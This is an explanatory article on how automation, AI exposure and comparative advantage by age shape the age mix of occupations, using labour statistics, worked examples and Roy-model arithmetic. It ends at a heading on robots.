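# How automation, technology exposure and comparative advantage shape the age mix of occupations

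## What is an occupation's age mix, and what can change it?

An occupation's age mix is the distribution of its workers across ages. In 2025, two in five American bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks were 55 or older, compared with one in twenty fast food and counter workers, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date*. The median age was nearly 50 for the bookkeeping clerks and 22 for the fast food workers. The Bureau's *Employed persons by detailed occupation and age* gives 2024 median ages of 55.8 for farmers and ranchers, 52.2 for chief executives and 38.8 for software developers, compared with 42.2 for everyone in work.

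Such figures raise two questions. The first is why age mixes differ between occupations at a single date. Possible reasons include physical demands, the years it takes to reach the job (few people become chief executives at 25) and comparative advantage, meaning a group's edge in one occupation relative to its edge in others. The second is why an occupation's age mix changes over time, which computers, robots and artificial intelligence (AI) may help explain. An answer to one question may not answer the other. Bookkeeping might have many older workers because desk work suits them, or because employers stopped recruiting young bookkeepers once software did much of the work, and the 2025 figure is consistent with both explanations.

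### Measuring the age mix

The most common measure of age mix is the older share, the percentage of an occupation's workers who are older, usually meaning aged 50 and over. The young share is the percentage who are below an upper age limit, which varies between studies. A third measure is the mean or median age.

Two occupations can be similar on one of these measures and differ on another. In 2025, 21 percent of registered nurses and 22 percent of retail salespeople were 55 or over. But 28 percent of the salespeople were under 25, compared with 6 percent of the nurses, and the median salesperson was more than six years younger than the median nurse. Retail employs many students and many people near retirement, and the older share counts only the second group.

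The measures can also diverge over time. *This Job is "Getting Old"* (Autor and Dorn, 2009) followed 330 US occupations from 1980 to 2005. In the average occupation, the mean age rose by about 3.3 years, but the share of workers aged 55 to 64 rose by less than one percentage point. As the baby boomers left their twenties, the share aged 16 to 29 fell by about 13 points and the share aged 30 to 54 rose by 12.

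Some researchers measure both the number of young workers and their share, as *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2025) does for people under 30. The number is a useful check because the young share can fall when older people join, even if no young workers leave.

The age at which "older" begins is a convention, but not an arbitrary one. *The Rise of Age-Friendly Jobs* (Acemoglu, Mühlbach and Scott, 2022) starts at 50 because the share of Americans in work peaks at ages 45 to 49. The pattern was similar in 2025, when 81 percent of people aged 45 to 49 had a job, compared with 79 percent at 50 to 54, 73 percent at 55 to 59 and 57 percent at 60 to 64. The case for starting at 55 is partly practical. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its occupation tables in brackets of 45 to 54, 55 to 64, and 65 and over, so using 50 requires the individual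 survey records. In 2025, 33 percent of employed Americans were 50 or over and 23 percent were 55 or over, so readers need to know which starting age each study used before comparing their figures.

An occupation's age mix also changes because the whole workforce is ageing. Acemoglu and colleagues report that one US worker in five was over 50 in 1990 and one in three in 2020. People aged 50 to 74 account for 28 million of the 42 million workers the country added in between. An occupation whose share of workers over 50 rose from 20 to 33 percent over those thirty years aged only as fast as the workforce. One whose share rose from 20 to 28 percent got older but became younger relative to the workforce. Most of the interesting claims about technology and age concern this relative change.

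The benchmark changes with the period. The older share of all employment was about the same in 2025 as in 2020, although the two figures come from different surveys, so small differences between them mean little. If an occupation's older share has jumped since 2020, the general trend probably doesn't explain it.

### The flows behind the older share

Five flows can change an occupation's older share: young hiring, older hiring, birthdays, young departures and older departures. Hiring here includes people who switch in from another occupation, and departures include retirement, dismissal, resignation, death and switching out. From one year to the next:

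- older workers next year = older workers now + older hires + fiftieth birthdays − older departures
- younger workers next year = younger workers now + young hires − fiftieth birthdays − young departures

Birthdays appear in both lines because a worker who turns 50 leaves one group and joins the other without changing jobs.

Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers, 250 of them over 50. Each year 25 workers turn 50, 25 older workers leave, 75 younger workers leave and employers hire 100 young people. The workers who turn 50 replace the older workers who leave, and the new hires replace the younger workers who leave or turn 50. As long as this pattern continues, the older share stays at 25 percent, even though the people change.

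If employers halve young hiring to 50, the occupation ends the year with 250 older workers but only 700 younger ones. The older share rises to 26.3 percent (250 out of 950), even though no employer hired an older worker and no older worker put off retirement. If the other flows stayed at the same numbers, five years of this would leave 250 older workers in a workforce of 750, an older share of one third.

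Any of the five flows could have produced the same first-year rise:

| What changes during the year | Older workers | All workers | Older share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 250 | 1,000 | 25.0% |
| Young hiring falls from 100 to 50 | 250 | 950 | 26.3% |
| Young departures rise from 75 to 125 | 250 | 950 | 26.3% |
| Older departures fall from 25 to 7 | 268 | 1,018 | 26.3% |
| Older hiring rises from 0 to 18 | 268 | 1,018 | 26.3% |
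| Fiftieth birthdays rise from 25 to 38 | 263 | 1,000 | 26.3% |

Older workers moved into the occupation in only one of these cases, so a rising older share is weak evidence that a job has come to suit older people better. Total employment helps a little to tell the cases apart, since the occupation shrinks in some and grows in others. But it can't distinguish a hiring freeze from layoffs among the young, because both leave the same headcount and the same share. To separate these two, Dominski and colleagues look at unemployment among young people who have already held a job in the occupation. Layoffs should raise that rate, while a hiring freeze need not, because the young people who aren't hired never held the job.

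### Where the figures come from

Research on this subject joins two kinds of data, descriptions of jobs and counts of the people in them.

The descriptions mostly come from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Acemoglu and colleagues used a version covering 873 occupations, with 16,804 tasks and 244 other attributes, such as abilities, skills, work values and working conditions. Each item has a rating for how much it matters in each occupation, so "stamina" can score high for one job and low for another. The three economists used these entries to build their age-friendliness index, which scores how closely an occupation's description matches the job features that older workers value most.

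O\*NET has two weaknesses for this purpose. It has one entry per occupation, so a 23-year-old trainee and a 61-year-old veteran with the same job title get the same description. But younger workers tend to concentrate on a narrower set of tasks, as Dominski and colleagues point out, and a technology that takes over those tasks would harm them more. The database is also fairly new, so Acemoglu and colleagues had to estimate what jobs were like in 1990 by extrapolating backwards from releases dated 2002 to 2022.

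For long-run data on workers, researchers take age and occupation from the census for years up to 2000 and from the American Community Survey, an annual Census Bureau survey, for later years. The survey is attractive because of its size. *Who Uses AI?* (2026), a study of how to measure AI exposure, draws on 13.1 million of its records for 2015 to 2024, covering 553 occupations. But these sources don't follow the same people from year to year, so they show how many older and younger workers an occupation has, and researchers must infer how workers move in and out of it. The official list of occupations also changes between censuses, so Autor and Dorn had to merge categories to get 330 that they could follow for 25 years.

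The Current Population Survey is smaller and faster, reaching about 60,000 households a month and releasing individual records within weeks. That makes it a natural choice for studying something as recent as generative AI. Its estimates for small occupations are noisy, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't publish a median age for occupations with fewer than about 50,000 workers. The 2025 averages cover only eleven months because a government shutdown stopped the October survey. The survey's main advantage is that interviewers return to the same households, so a researcher can check whether a 60-year-old who had a job at one interview is still employed at a later one. The Center for Retirement Research's *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?* measures departures this way.

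### Three kinds of exposure measure

To link technology to workers' ages, researchers measure each occupation's exposure, which is how much of its work a given technology could do or speed up. These measures fall into three groups, one for each wave of technology.

The first concerns computers and uses the idea of a routine task, one that follows rules precise enough for a programmer to write down. Autor and Dorn rate every occupation from 0 to 10 on its routine content and on its manual content, meaning work that requires physical adaptability or dealing with people in person. An occupation's routine task intensity is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its routine rating to its manual rating. An occupation rated 8 for routine and 2 for manual work scores ln(8/2), about 1.4. Reversing the ratings gives −1.4, and equal ratings give zero. They then rescale the scores so one unit equals one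 standard deviation, a typical gap between an occupation and the average. In 1980, six of the ten most routine-intensive occupations were clerical or accounting jobs, while the ten least routine-intensive were in-person service jobs and driving jobs.

Much of the research on robots starts from counts of industrial robots installed in each industry, so it measures exposure by industry or region and can only infer the exposure of occupations indirectly. Webb (2020) instead matched verb-noun pairs in patents with the same pairs in O\*NET task descriptions to score individual occupations on their exposure to both robots and AI.

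Measures of AI exposure usually start again from the O\*NET task list, and each task is rated using experts, patents or language models. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews all three approaches. A widely used score for GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in 2023, is based on whether the model could at least halve the time a task takes. In the version used in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a task counts in full if the model could do this alone and counts half if it would need additional software. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, of which three count in full and four count half, its exposure is (3 + 4 × ½) / 10, or 0.5.

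Exposure scores don't measure use. An occupation can be highly exposed to AI without using it, because the employer has not bought any, the law forbids it, or people are cheaper. *Who Uses AI?* finds that even records of what people ask chatbots to do mix what AI can do with which occupations happen to use a given platform. A high score also doesn't show who gains. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, distinguish technology that reduces the labour a task needs from technology that makes workers more productive while leaving them in charge, but many exposure scores combine the two. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues conclude that there is no accepted interpretation of what a high AI exposure score means for a worker. This seems right, and is a reason to treat exposure as a starting point for looking at employment data.

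### R-squared and partial R-squared

R-squared is the standard measure of how much of the difference between occupations any one of these scores explains. It is the share of variation that a regression (a formula fitted to predict one quantity from others) accounts for.

Suppose older workers make up 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of the workers in four occupations. The average share is 25 percent. The distances from it are 15, 5, 5 and 15 points, and their squares add up to 500, which is the total variation to explain. If the first two occupations involve heavy physical work and the last two do not, the best prediction from that fact alone is 15 percent for the heavy jobs and 35 percent for the light ones. Each prediction is off by 5 points, so the squared errors add up to 100. The heavy-work distinction therefore accounts for 400 of the 500, an R-squared of 0.8.

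Heavy jobs may also be badly paid, however, so pay might be just as good a predictor. Partial R-squared accounts for this by measuring the share of the squared misses left over by pay that heaviness removes. If pay alone leaves squared misses of 125, and adding heaviness brings them down to 100, heaviness has removed 25 of the 125, so its partial R-squared is 0.2. Pay could also explain most of what heaviness seemed to explain.

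A variable with a low partial R-squared can still have an effect. For example, lighter work could reliably raise the older share by two percentage points in every occupation, while licensing rules, past hiring booms and the cost of changing careers move it by twenty. The partial R-squared for lighter work would then be close to zero.

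## What does comparative advantage by age mean, and what would it predict?

The idea that bookkeeping has many older workers because desk work suits them is a claim about comparative advantage. It requires only that age reduces their performance less in desk work than in other work, so it can be true even if older people are no better at desk work than younger people.

Suppose a young worker can produce 10 units a day of either desk work or lifting, while an older worker can produce 9 units of desk work or 6 of lifting. The older worker is less productive at both jobs but has a comparative advantage in desk work, because the older worker gives up 1.5 units of desk work (9/6) for each unit of lifting, while the young worker gives up only one.

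If both workers split the day evenly between the two jobs, together they produce 9.5 units of desk work and 8 of lifting. If the older worker stays at the desk and the young one lifts for 95 percent of the day and spends the rest at the desk, they produce the same amount of desk work but 9.5 units of lifting. This can happen without anyone planning it. If both kinds of output sell for the same price and workers are paid in proportion to their output, the older worker earns 50 percent more at the desk than by lifting, and will probably choose the desk.

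If age lowered output by 10 percent in every job, older workers would earn less, but they would have no comparative advantage in any job and so no reason to choose different occupations from younger workers. Likewise, experience that raises output by the same percentage in every job increases workers' pay without giving them a reason to change occupations.

### Abilities that change with age

Psychologists distinguish fluid abilities, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems and processing information quickly, from crystallised ones, such as vocabulary and accumulated knowledge. On average, fluid abilities decline from early adulthood, while crystallised abilities hold steady or increase well into later life. Strength and endurance also decline, which is the usual reason for expecting older workers to do relatively well in desk jobs.

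"Desk work" is a crude category for comparing age groups because it includes both tasks that rely on fluid ability, such as learning a new software package every year, and tasks that rely more on knowledge, such as judging whether a set of accounts looks wrong. Experience can also be an advantage outside office work. According to research on industrial robots, middle-aged workers have an advantage in manual production.

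Much work experience is specific to one occupation. Thirty years of carpentry give a carpenter a comparative advantage in carpentry, and thirty years of accounting do the same for an accountant. This makes older workers likely to stay in their occupations, but it doesn't make any particular type of work better suited to older people in general.

### What older workers would give up pay for

Comparative advantage can also come from preferences. If two people lift equally well but one hates lifting, that person will need higher pay to take a lifting job and will tend to work in another occupation.

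*The Value of Working Conditions in the United States* (Maestas, Mullen and colleagues, 2019) provides the most detailed US evidence on how such preferences vary with age. The economists asked 1,815 workers aged 25 to 71 to choose ten times between two imaginary jobs. Most of the jobs resembled the worker's own. Two features other than pay, such as physical demands or control over the schedule, varied at random, and each job's hourly pay fell within 25 percent of the worker's current wage. The economists used the choices to estimate how much of their pay workers would give up for each feature.

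On average, workers would give up 14.9 percent of their pay to have a job with moderate rather than heavy physical activity. Among workers aged 62 and over, the figure was 30.1 percent, so a typical worker in that group would be about as happy with a moderately physical job at $14 an hour as with a heavy one at $20. Setting one's own schedule was worth 7.0 percent of pay at ages 25 to 34 and 14.6 percent at 62 and over. Working alone, rather than in a team that the employer judges as a whole, was worth 3.3 percent in the younger group and 17.8 percent in the older one.

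A job feature can affect the age mix when age groups value it differently. Workers would give up about 5 percent of their pay for training in transferable skills, but Maestas and colleagues found less evidence that this figure varies with age, so there is little reason to expect jobs that offer such training to have an older or younger workforce. The age difference is large when all the features are combined. Moving from the worst possible job to the best was worth 47.5 percent of pay at ages 25 to 34, 58.9 percent at 50 to 61 and 74.5 percent at 62 and over, according to the University of Oregon's *Study finds job perks may be worth more than a raise*, which gives figures from the version published in 2023. The age-friendliness index takes its weights from this research.

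I'm-willing-to-pay answers are cheap to give, and Maestas and colleagues checked them against what people later did.

Three years later, people who had kept a feature such as a relaxed pace or the option to work from home had valued it more in the experiment than people who had lost it. Among those who lacked a feature at the start, the researchers found no clear difference in how much it had been valued by people who later gained it and people who didn't. The stated preferences therefore seem to predict which features workers keep better than which ones they gain.

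If older workers already hold lighter jobs, some of their stronger preference for light work could reflect the jobs they have. Workers in physically intense jobs put roughly no value on sitting, while those who already sat for most of the day valued it at 16 percent of pay. People who mind physical work may have left it, or people may come to value whatever they are used to.

Research on flexible hours points in the same direction, though its samples are weaker. Ameriks, Briggs and colleagues (2020), in *Older Americans Would Work Longer if Jobs Were Flexible*, asked older Americans about hypothetical job offers based on their own work histories. About 40 percent of the retirees would go back to a job like their last one, and 60 percent would if they could choose the schedule, according to a 2018 summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. One in five would take a 20 percent cut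 in hourly pay for that flexibility. But the sample overrepresents wealthy households, who can better afford to trade pay for convenience. Hudomiet and colleagues (2019), whose survey Acemoglu and colleagues also draw on, found that older workers want flexible hours, less stress, shorter commutes and less physically and mentally demanding work. Their survey didn't measure how much pay workers would give up for any of these.

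The newest estimates give less support to the idea that better conditions draw older workers into new jobs. Groneck, Kantarci and colleagues (2026), in *Willingness to Pay for Job Characteristics in Later Life*, surveyed a representative Dutch panel aged 45 to 75 and analysed the answers of 1,018 people in work. Each person imagined losing their job and being offered another that differed in only one respect, then gave the lowest salary they would accept.

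Men in low-stress jobs wanted an average of about €19,200 extra a year to take a stressful one, while men in stressful jobs would give up only about €2,200 for a calmer one. Men also wanted €11,200 to take a more physical job, but on average would give up nothing for a less physical one. Groneck and colleagues attribute these gaps to loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. Sorting could also explain some of the gap for stress, since the people who most dislike stress may have left stressful jobs years earlier.

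The survey answers are noisy, since about three in ten people asked for a raise to accept a job identical to their own. Nobody surveyed was under 45, so there is no comparison with workers in their twenties. Among those surveyed, differences by age were modest, and largest for stressful and physical work. So there is fairly good evidence that older workers dislike strain more, but rather less that they will change occupation to avoid it.

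### From two workers to a whole occupation

Real workers differ in their talents, so not every older worker will choose the desk. The standard way to model this is a Roy model, in which each person compares what they could get in every occupation and takes the best option. *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth* (Hsieh, Hurst and colleagues, 2019) uses a version to study why the share of American doctors and lawyers who were white men fell from 94 percent in 1960 to 62 percent in 2010. It groups people by race and sex, but the same arithmetic works for age.

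In simplified form, a person from group g could earn w_j × A_gj × ε in occupation j, where w_j is the occupation's wage per unit of output, A_gj is the group's productivity in that occupation, and ε is the person's own talent for it. Each person draws a separate ε for every occupation from a Fréchet distribution, in which the chance of a draw below x is exp(−x^−θ). With θ = 2, about 37 percent of draws fall below 1 and about 11 percent exceed 3, so a few people are far more talented than most.

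Economists like this distribution because it gives a simple answer to a messy problem. The fraction of group g that chooses occupation j is:

- (w_j × A_gj)^θ / Φ_g

Φ_g is the sum of the same expression, (w × A)^θ, over all occupations, so it measures how good the group's options are overall. Multiplying by the group's size, N, gives the number of people. Dividing older workers by younger workers then gives:

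- older workers in j / younger workers in j = (N_old / N_young) × (A_old,j / A_young,j)^θ × (Φ_young / Φ_old)

In the example, the older worker is 0.9 times as productive as the younger one at desk work and 0.6 times as productive at lifting. With θ = 2, the ratio of older to younger workers is therefore (0.9/0.6)^2 = 2.25 times as high in desk work as in lifting. We call this figure the relative odds.

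The parameter θ governs how strongly groups sort. When θ is high, people within a group have similar talents, so most of them follow the group's advantage. When it is low, individual talent matters more. Hsieh and colleagues estimated θ at 1.52 from the spread of wages and at 2.57 from how people's willingness to work responds to pay, and chose 2 as a compromise. They also tried 1.5 and 4, which would put the relative odds in the example at 1.8 and 5.1. The same difference in ability could therefore produce mild or severe age sorting, depending on θ, which economists don't know very precisely.

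Even with θ = 2, group averages are poor predictors for individuals. If both jobs pay the same per unit, 31 percent of older workers in the example choose lifting, because their own talent for it outweighs their group's disadvantage. A randomly chosen older worker would do better than a randomly chosen young one about 45 percent of the time at the desk and about 26 percent of the time at lifting, so an employer who used age to decide who could lift would make many mistakes.

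Preferences fit into the same formula. Suppose older and younger workers are equally productive everywhere, but older workers would give up 30 percent of their pay to avoid lifting and younger workers 10 percent. They then behave as if their lifting output were 7 and 9, respectively, and the relative odds are (9/7)^2, or about 1.7.

In Hsieh and colleagues' model, the term that separates groups combines ability, shared preferences, discrimination and barriers to acquiring skills. An employer who refuses to train anyone over 55 would therefore have the same effect on the age mix as a real decline in ability. Hsieh and colleagues separate some of these forces by assuming that the relative talent of different groups stays constant over time. That assumption is plausible for men and women but harder to defend for age groups, because people who are 60 today had different schooling and careers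 from people who were 60 in 1990.

Researchers also cannot use wages alone to find out where older workers have the advantage. In the example, older workers earn about 24 percent less than younger ones on average in both desk work and lifting. Desk work attracts older people with only moderate talent for it, which lowers their average pay there. Only the most talented older lifters stay in lifting, which raises their average pay there. If talents follow a Fréchet distribution, these effects exactly offset the difference in group productivity. Hsieh and colleagues show that the offset weakens if people choose jobs by personal taste instead of talent. Even so, as they argue, the jobs people hold are better evidence of comparative advantage than the wages they earn.

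### Why a pay cut alone can't make one occupation age faster

The occupation's wage, w_j, appears in the formula for each group's choice but cancels out of the ratio of older to younger workers because it affects both groups in the same proportion. This matters for claims about technology because if software lowers the value of desk work equally for everyone, people leave desk jobs, but older workers' odds of doing desk work relative to younger workers' odds don't change.

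The table shows an example of this with 1,000 older and 1,000 younger workers. Each cell lists the numbers of older and younger workers, followed by the older share.

| Situation | Desk | Lifting | Relative odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 692, 500 (58.1%) | 308, 500 (38.1%) | 2.25 |
| Desk pay falls 20%, everyone can move | 590, 390 (60.2%) | 410, 610 (40.2%) | 2.25 |
| Desk pay falls 20%, only the young can move | 692, 390 (64.0%) | 308, 610 (33.5%) | 3.52 |
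| Lifting aids raise older workers' output from 6 to 8 | 559, 500 (52.8%) | 441, 500 (46.9%) | 1.27 |

In the second row, the desk occupation shrinks by 18 percent and lifting grows, yet the older share rises by two percentage points in both. The workers who switch are younger than the average desk worker and older than the average lifter, so both occupations age while the workforce as a whole doesn't. A researcher who looked only at the desk occupation might conclude that the pay cut had driven out the young, and would miss that lifting had aged too.

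The wage still appears in Φ, since a fall in desk pay does more harm to the group that relies more on desk work. This changes the ratio of older to younger workers by the same factor in every occupation. Pensions work similarly. Hsieh and colleagues treat staying at home as another occupation, so if a better pension made retirement more attractive, the model would predict the same proportional fall in the number of older workers in every paid occupation.

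An ageing population also multiplies the ratio of older to younger workers by the same factor in every occupation, but the older workers' share rises by more percentage points in some occupations than in others. When the share of workers over 50 rose from one in five to one in three, the ratio doubled from 1:4 to 1:2. If it doubled in every occupation, an older share of 10 percent would rise to 18 percent, and one of 40 percent would rise to 57 percent. The second occupation would gain about twice as many points with no change in comparative advantage. Studies that compare percentage-point changes can mistake this difference for an effect of technology.

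### What could change the relative odds

Technology may change who is good at the work. Lifting aids that helped only older workers would narrow the age gap between the two occupations, as the last row of the table shows. Software that raised young workers' desk output from 10 to 12 while leaving older workers' output at 9 would also narrow it, cutting the relative odds from 2.25 to about 1.6.

Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, show how automation could change which workers a job suits without making anyone more or less skilled. In their model, a job bundles several tasks and a worker has to do all of them. When a machine takes over one task, workers spend more time on the rest, so the job rewards different skills. They estimate that language models shift office work from processing information towards dealing with customers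 and coordinating. People who chose these jobs because they were good with records tend to leave and lose pay. People who are good with customers stay and gain, and others enter because weak record-keeping no longer holds them back.

Freund and Mann's argument is about skills, not age, but it could also apply to age. Suppose a clerical job is half keeping records and half dealing with customers. Young clerks score 10 on records and 6 on customers, and older clerks score 8 on both, so both groups average 8. If software takes over the records, older clerks become a third more productive than young ones, and with θ = 2 the ratio of older to younger clerks rises by a factor of about 1.8 relative to jobs that haven't changed. If the two groups' skill scores were swapped, the same software would make the occupation younger, though the job's exposure score would be the same.

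Economists can try to measure these changes separately from changes in demand for an occupation. Burstein, Morales and Vogel (2019), in *Changes in Between-Group Inequality*, used data on how often different groups of workers in the same occupation worked with computers. They attribute roughly 60 percent of the rise in the US skill premium (the extra pay of more educated workers) between 1984 and 2003 to computerisation alone. Adding shifts in demand for occupations brings the figure to roughly 80 percent. These results concern education, so they don't measure how much computers changed the comparative advantage of older workers.

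The result that wages cancel out also fails when switching occupations is difficult. In the third row of the table, desk pay falls by 20 percent and only young workers can switch. The desk workforce becomes much older and the lifting workforce younger, although nobody's ability or preferences have changed.

Hsieh and colleagues' model contains an extreme version of this, because workers choose an occupation once, when young, and keep it for life. If an occupation's wage falls, fewer young people enter but existing workers stay, so the occupation gets older. The wage cancels out of a comparison between two groups only if they choose at the same time and under the same conditions.

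A more realistic version of the model lets people switch occupations at a cost. Koca (2025), in *AI Automation and Labor Market Outcomes*, estimates such a model using 1998–2021 employment records for a 2 percent sample of people in Germany. Workers of the same age and schooling can have very different comparative advantages, and those with a strong advantage in one or two occupations lose more by leaving than generalists do. In simulations of AI automation, the generalists fare better. If decades in one job turn people into specialists, older workers will find it harder to leave a declining occupation. They also have fewer years to earn back the cost of retraining.

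Hiring can help distinguish the two explanations. If an occupation has come to favour older workers, they should be joining it, whereas the difficulty of changing occupations would only explain why those already there stay.

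## Do older workers hold jobs that are physically lighter or less exposed to automation?

Older workers in the United States hold physically lighter jobs than younger workers, as we would expect if age reduces performance less at desk work than at lifting. The difference is small before about 65, and after that it partly reflects people leaving work rather than moving to easier jobs. Whether older workers are less exposed to automation depends on the technology, because the jobs that robots could change are mostly different from those that AI could change.

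### Physical demands by age

Acemoglu and colleagues averaged O\*NET scores for job features across the occupations that Americans of different ages held in 2020. The scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the job involves more of the feature.

| Feature of the occupation | 15–24 | 25–49 | 50–64 | 65–74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical abilities | 0.211 | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.156 |
| Coordination and dexterity | 0.251 | 0.231 | 0.229 | 0.212 |
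| Job hazards | 0.170 | 0.173 | 0.171 | 0.152 |
| Harsh environmental conditions | 0.291 | 0.283 | 0.284 | 0.261 |
| Cognitive abilities | 0.419 | 0.451 | 0.450 | 0.449 |

Physical demands drop most when people leave the jobs they held as teenagers and students. The score falls by only 0.005 between the 25–49 and 50–64 groups, and by another 0.014 in the oldest group.

The physical score averages 0.291 in the least age-friendly quarter of jobs and 0.110 in the most age-friendly quarter, a gap of 0.181. The difference in score between workers aged 25 to 49 and those aged 50 to 64 is about 3 percent of that gap, and for workers aged 65 to 74 it is about 10 percent.

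O\*NET gives everyone in an occupation the same score, so its averages don't change when a 60-year-old warehouse worker leaves the heaviest boxes to a younger colleague. Surveys that ask workers about their own jobs can capture such differences, and they show a somewhat larger gap between age groups. The Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, analysed a 2018 survey in which 50.3 percent of workers aged 50 to 70 had a physically demanding job, compared with 55.5 percent of those aged 35 to 49. A job counted as physically demanding if the worker spent at least a quarter of the time moving heavy loads, lifting people or working in tiring or painful positions. For heavy loads alone, the figures were 36.1 and 43.3 percent.

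In the same survey, age gaps were larger for work pressure than for physical work. Of the older group, 19.1 percent worked at very high speed all or almost all the time, compared with 31.8 percent of the younger group. Yet the O\*NET score for pace and scheduling is slightly higher for workers aged 50 to 64 than for those aged 25 to 49. This may be because older workers have calmer duties than younger colleagues in the same occupation, but the two sources also define pace differently.

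The share of older workers with heavy jobs depends a lot on the definition. The Economic Policy Institute's *Many older workers have physically demanding jobs* (2022) uses a stricter one, counting only jobs that require lots of physical effort all or most of the time. In 2018, just under a third of workers aged 55 to 64 had such a job, as did just under a quarter of those aged 65 and over. The table adds the institute's companion figures by sex and ethnicity.

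| Share in physically demanding jobs, 2018 | 55–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | 31.6% | 24.1% |
| No college degree | 41.1% | 32.3% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | 15.0% | 14.5% |
| White men | 29.5% | 15.9% |
| White women | 25.6% | 26.2% |
| Black men | 48.2% | 43.1% |
| Black women | 41.4% | 33.1% |
| Hispanic men | 47.1% | 37.2% |
| Hispanic women | 43.1% | 43.8% |

Education matters much more than age in whether someone has a heavy job. Among people aged 55 to 64, those without a degree were 26 percentage points more likely to have one than graduates, while the overall difference between the two age groups was 7.5 points. The difference by age was largest for white men, and there was almost none for white or Hispanic women. Some of these groups are probably small, so differences of a few points may not mean much.

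Cole, Cowell and colleagues (2022), in *The Distribution of Occupational Tasks in the United States*, found a similar divide across ages 16 to 67. They matched O\*NET task scores to 13.2 million census survey records from 2005 to 2019. Older White men and women worked in much less physical occupations than younger ones. Physical demands declined far more slowly with age for Black and Hispanic workers, and Black and Hispanic men worked in some of the most physically demanding occupations at every age. A national average that falls slightly with age therefore combines a steep decline for some groups with almost none for others.

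In Europe, older workers are on average in slightly more physically demanding jobs than younger ones. The OECD's *Harnessing work potential at all ages* applied O\*NET descriptions to workers in 26 European countries in 2018–20. Compared with people aged 25 to 34, those aged 55 to 64 were in occupations that required 3 percent more physical strength and 4 percent more stamina, and had 4 percent more hazards. The American physical score, by contrast, is about 3 percent lower at ages 50 to 64 than at 25 to 49.

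Education might explain this, since young adults in many European countries are much more likely than their parents' generation to have a degree, which keeps them out of manual work. The OECD also gives each country equal weight, so Estonia counts as much as Germany. The different comparison groups are not the explanation, since Europeans aged 35 to 44 had the same strength and stamina scores as those aged 25 to 34. Whatever the reason, the European figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that workers generally move to lighter jobs as they age.

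### Moving to lighter work or leaving work

Even the American decline after 65 could come from survivor selection, without anyone moving to a lighter job. If people in heavy jobs stop working earlier, those still working at 70 will mostly be people who had light jobs all along.

The education figures show signs of selection. The overall shares of workers in heavy jobs, 31.6 percent at ages 55 to 64 and 24.1 percent at 65 and over, imply that graduates made up about 36 percent of the younger group and 46 percent of the older one. Older generations aren't generally better educated than younger ones, so the likely reason is that graduates keep working longer. If the graduate share had stayed at 36 percent, 25.8 percent of the oldest workers would have had heavy jobs instead of 24.1 percent. The higher graduate share accounts for nearly a quarter of the fall, before counting any selection among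 people with the same education.

Differences in exit rates also accumulate quickly. The Center for Retirement Research found that 14.1 percent of workers aged 55 and over in jobs with below-median AI exposure, which tend to be more physical, had stopped working a year later, compared with 11.7 percent in jobs with above-median exposure.

Suppose 100 people have heavy jobs at 55 and 100 have light ones, and they leave work at these two rates without switching between heavy and light jobs. Ten years later, 22 of the first group and 29 of the second are still working, so the share in heavy jobs has fallen from 50 to 43 percent. If heavy jobs have a physical score of 0.28 and light ones 0.14, close to the averages for the less and more age-friendly halves of American jobs, the average score falls by almost 0.01. That is about two-thirds of the actual fall in the average score between the 50–64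 and 65–74 groups. Early exits could therefore produce much of the decline, though the calculation is rough because some people return to work and low AI exposure is only a stand-in for heavy work.

The Economic Policy Institute provides more direct evidence by following Americans born between 1954 and 1968 through one occupation. From 2003 to 2018, the number of them working as construction labourers fell slightly, even though the occupation was growing rapidly. In 2018, when they were aged 50 to 64, they made up 20.6 percent of construction labourers but 26.9 percent of all workers. These counts don't show how many labourers left for easier jobs and how many stopped working.

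By contrast, the number of people from the same generation working as personal and home care aides more than doubled, and by 2018 those aged 50 to 64 made up 30.8 percent of the occupation. Aides often have to lift and move patients, so many people entered physically demanding work in middle age or later. Physical strength alone would not easily explain this age mix. Low barriers to entry, demand for carers and a lack of other options may matter more.

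Studies that follow individuals over time can distinguish workers who change occupations from those who stop working. Hyland used job histories from the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, and found that people often continue physical work late into their careers, with large differences by education. Pizzinelli and Tavares (2025), in *AI and the Future of Work in an Aging Economy*, found that American men aged 55 to 69 switched occupations less often than younger men between 2010 and 2019.

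Survivor selection is compatible with comparative advantage. A roofer who retires at 60 because of a bad back leaves the kind of job in which age is the greatest disadvantage. That retirement raises the older share of desk jobs relative to roofing, even though no older worker has moved into a desk job.

### Routine work

Routine tasks can be manual, like feeding a machine, or cognitive, like processing invoices. The OECD found that Europeans aged 55 to 64 were 14 percent more likely than those aged 25 to 34 to be in routine manual occupations. If 20 percent of the younger group had such jobs, for example, 22.8 percent of the older group would.

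The OECD concludes that older workers face a higher risk of losing their jobs to automation. But in the same data, older Europeans were 25 percent more likely to be in non-routine manual occupations, such as personal care, which are harder to automate with conventional machines. They do more routine and non-routine manual work, and the difference is larger for non-routine work. The 14 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that they are especially concentrated in routine work.

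Cole and colleagues found that routine manual work in the United States generally declines with age, and declines faster for white workers than for Black and Hispanic workers. Routine cognitive work rises with age among women and falls among men. White women start near the 25th percentile for this work, pass the 75th around age 45 and reach the 90th in their early sixties. White men start near the 50th percentile and fall to the bottom by age 67.

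These percentiles rank the averages of demographic groups, so modest differences in the work can look large. They also compare people of different ages in the same period. A woman who was 62 in 2010 may have entered clerical work in the 1960s or 1970s, when women had difficulty entering many other careers, and a woman who was 25 in 2010 may never do that work. Still, the contrast between men and women is a good reason not to rely on a single figure for older workers' exposure to office computers.

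### Robots

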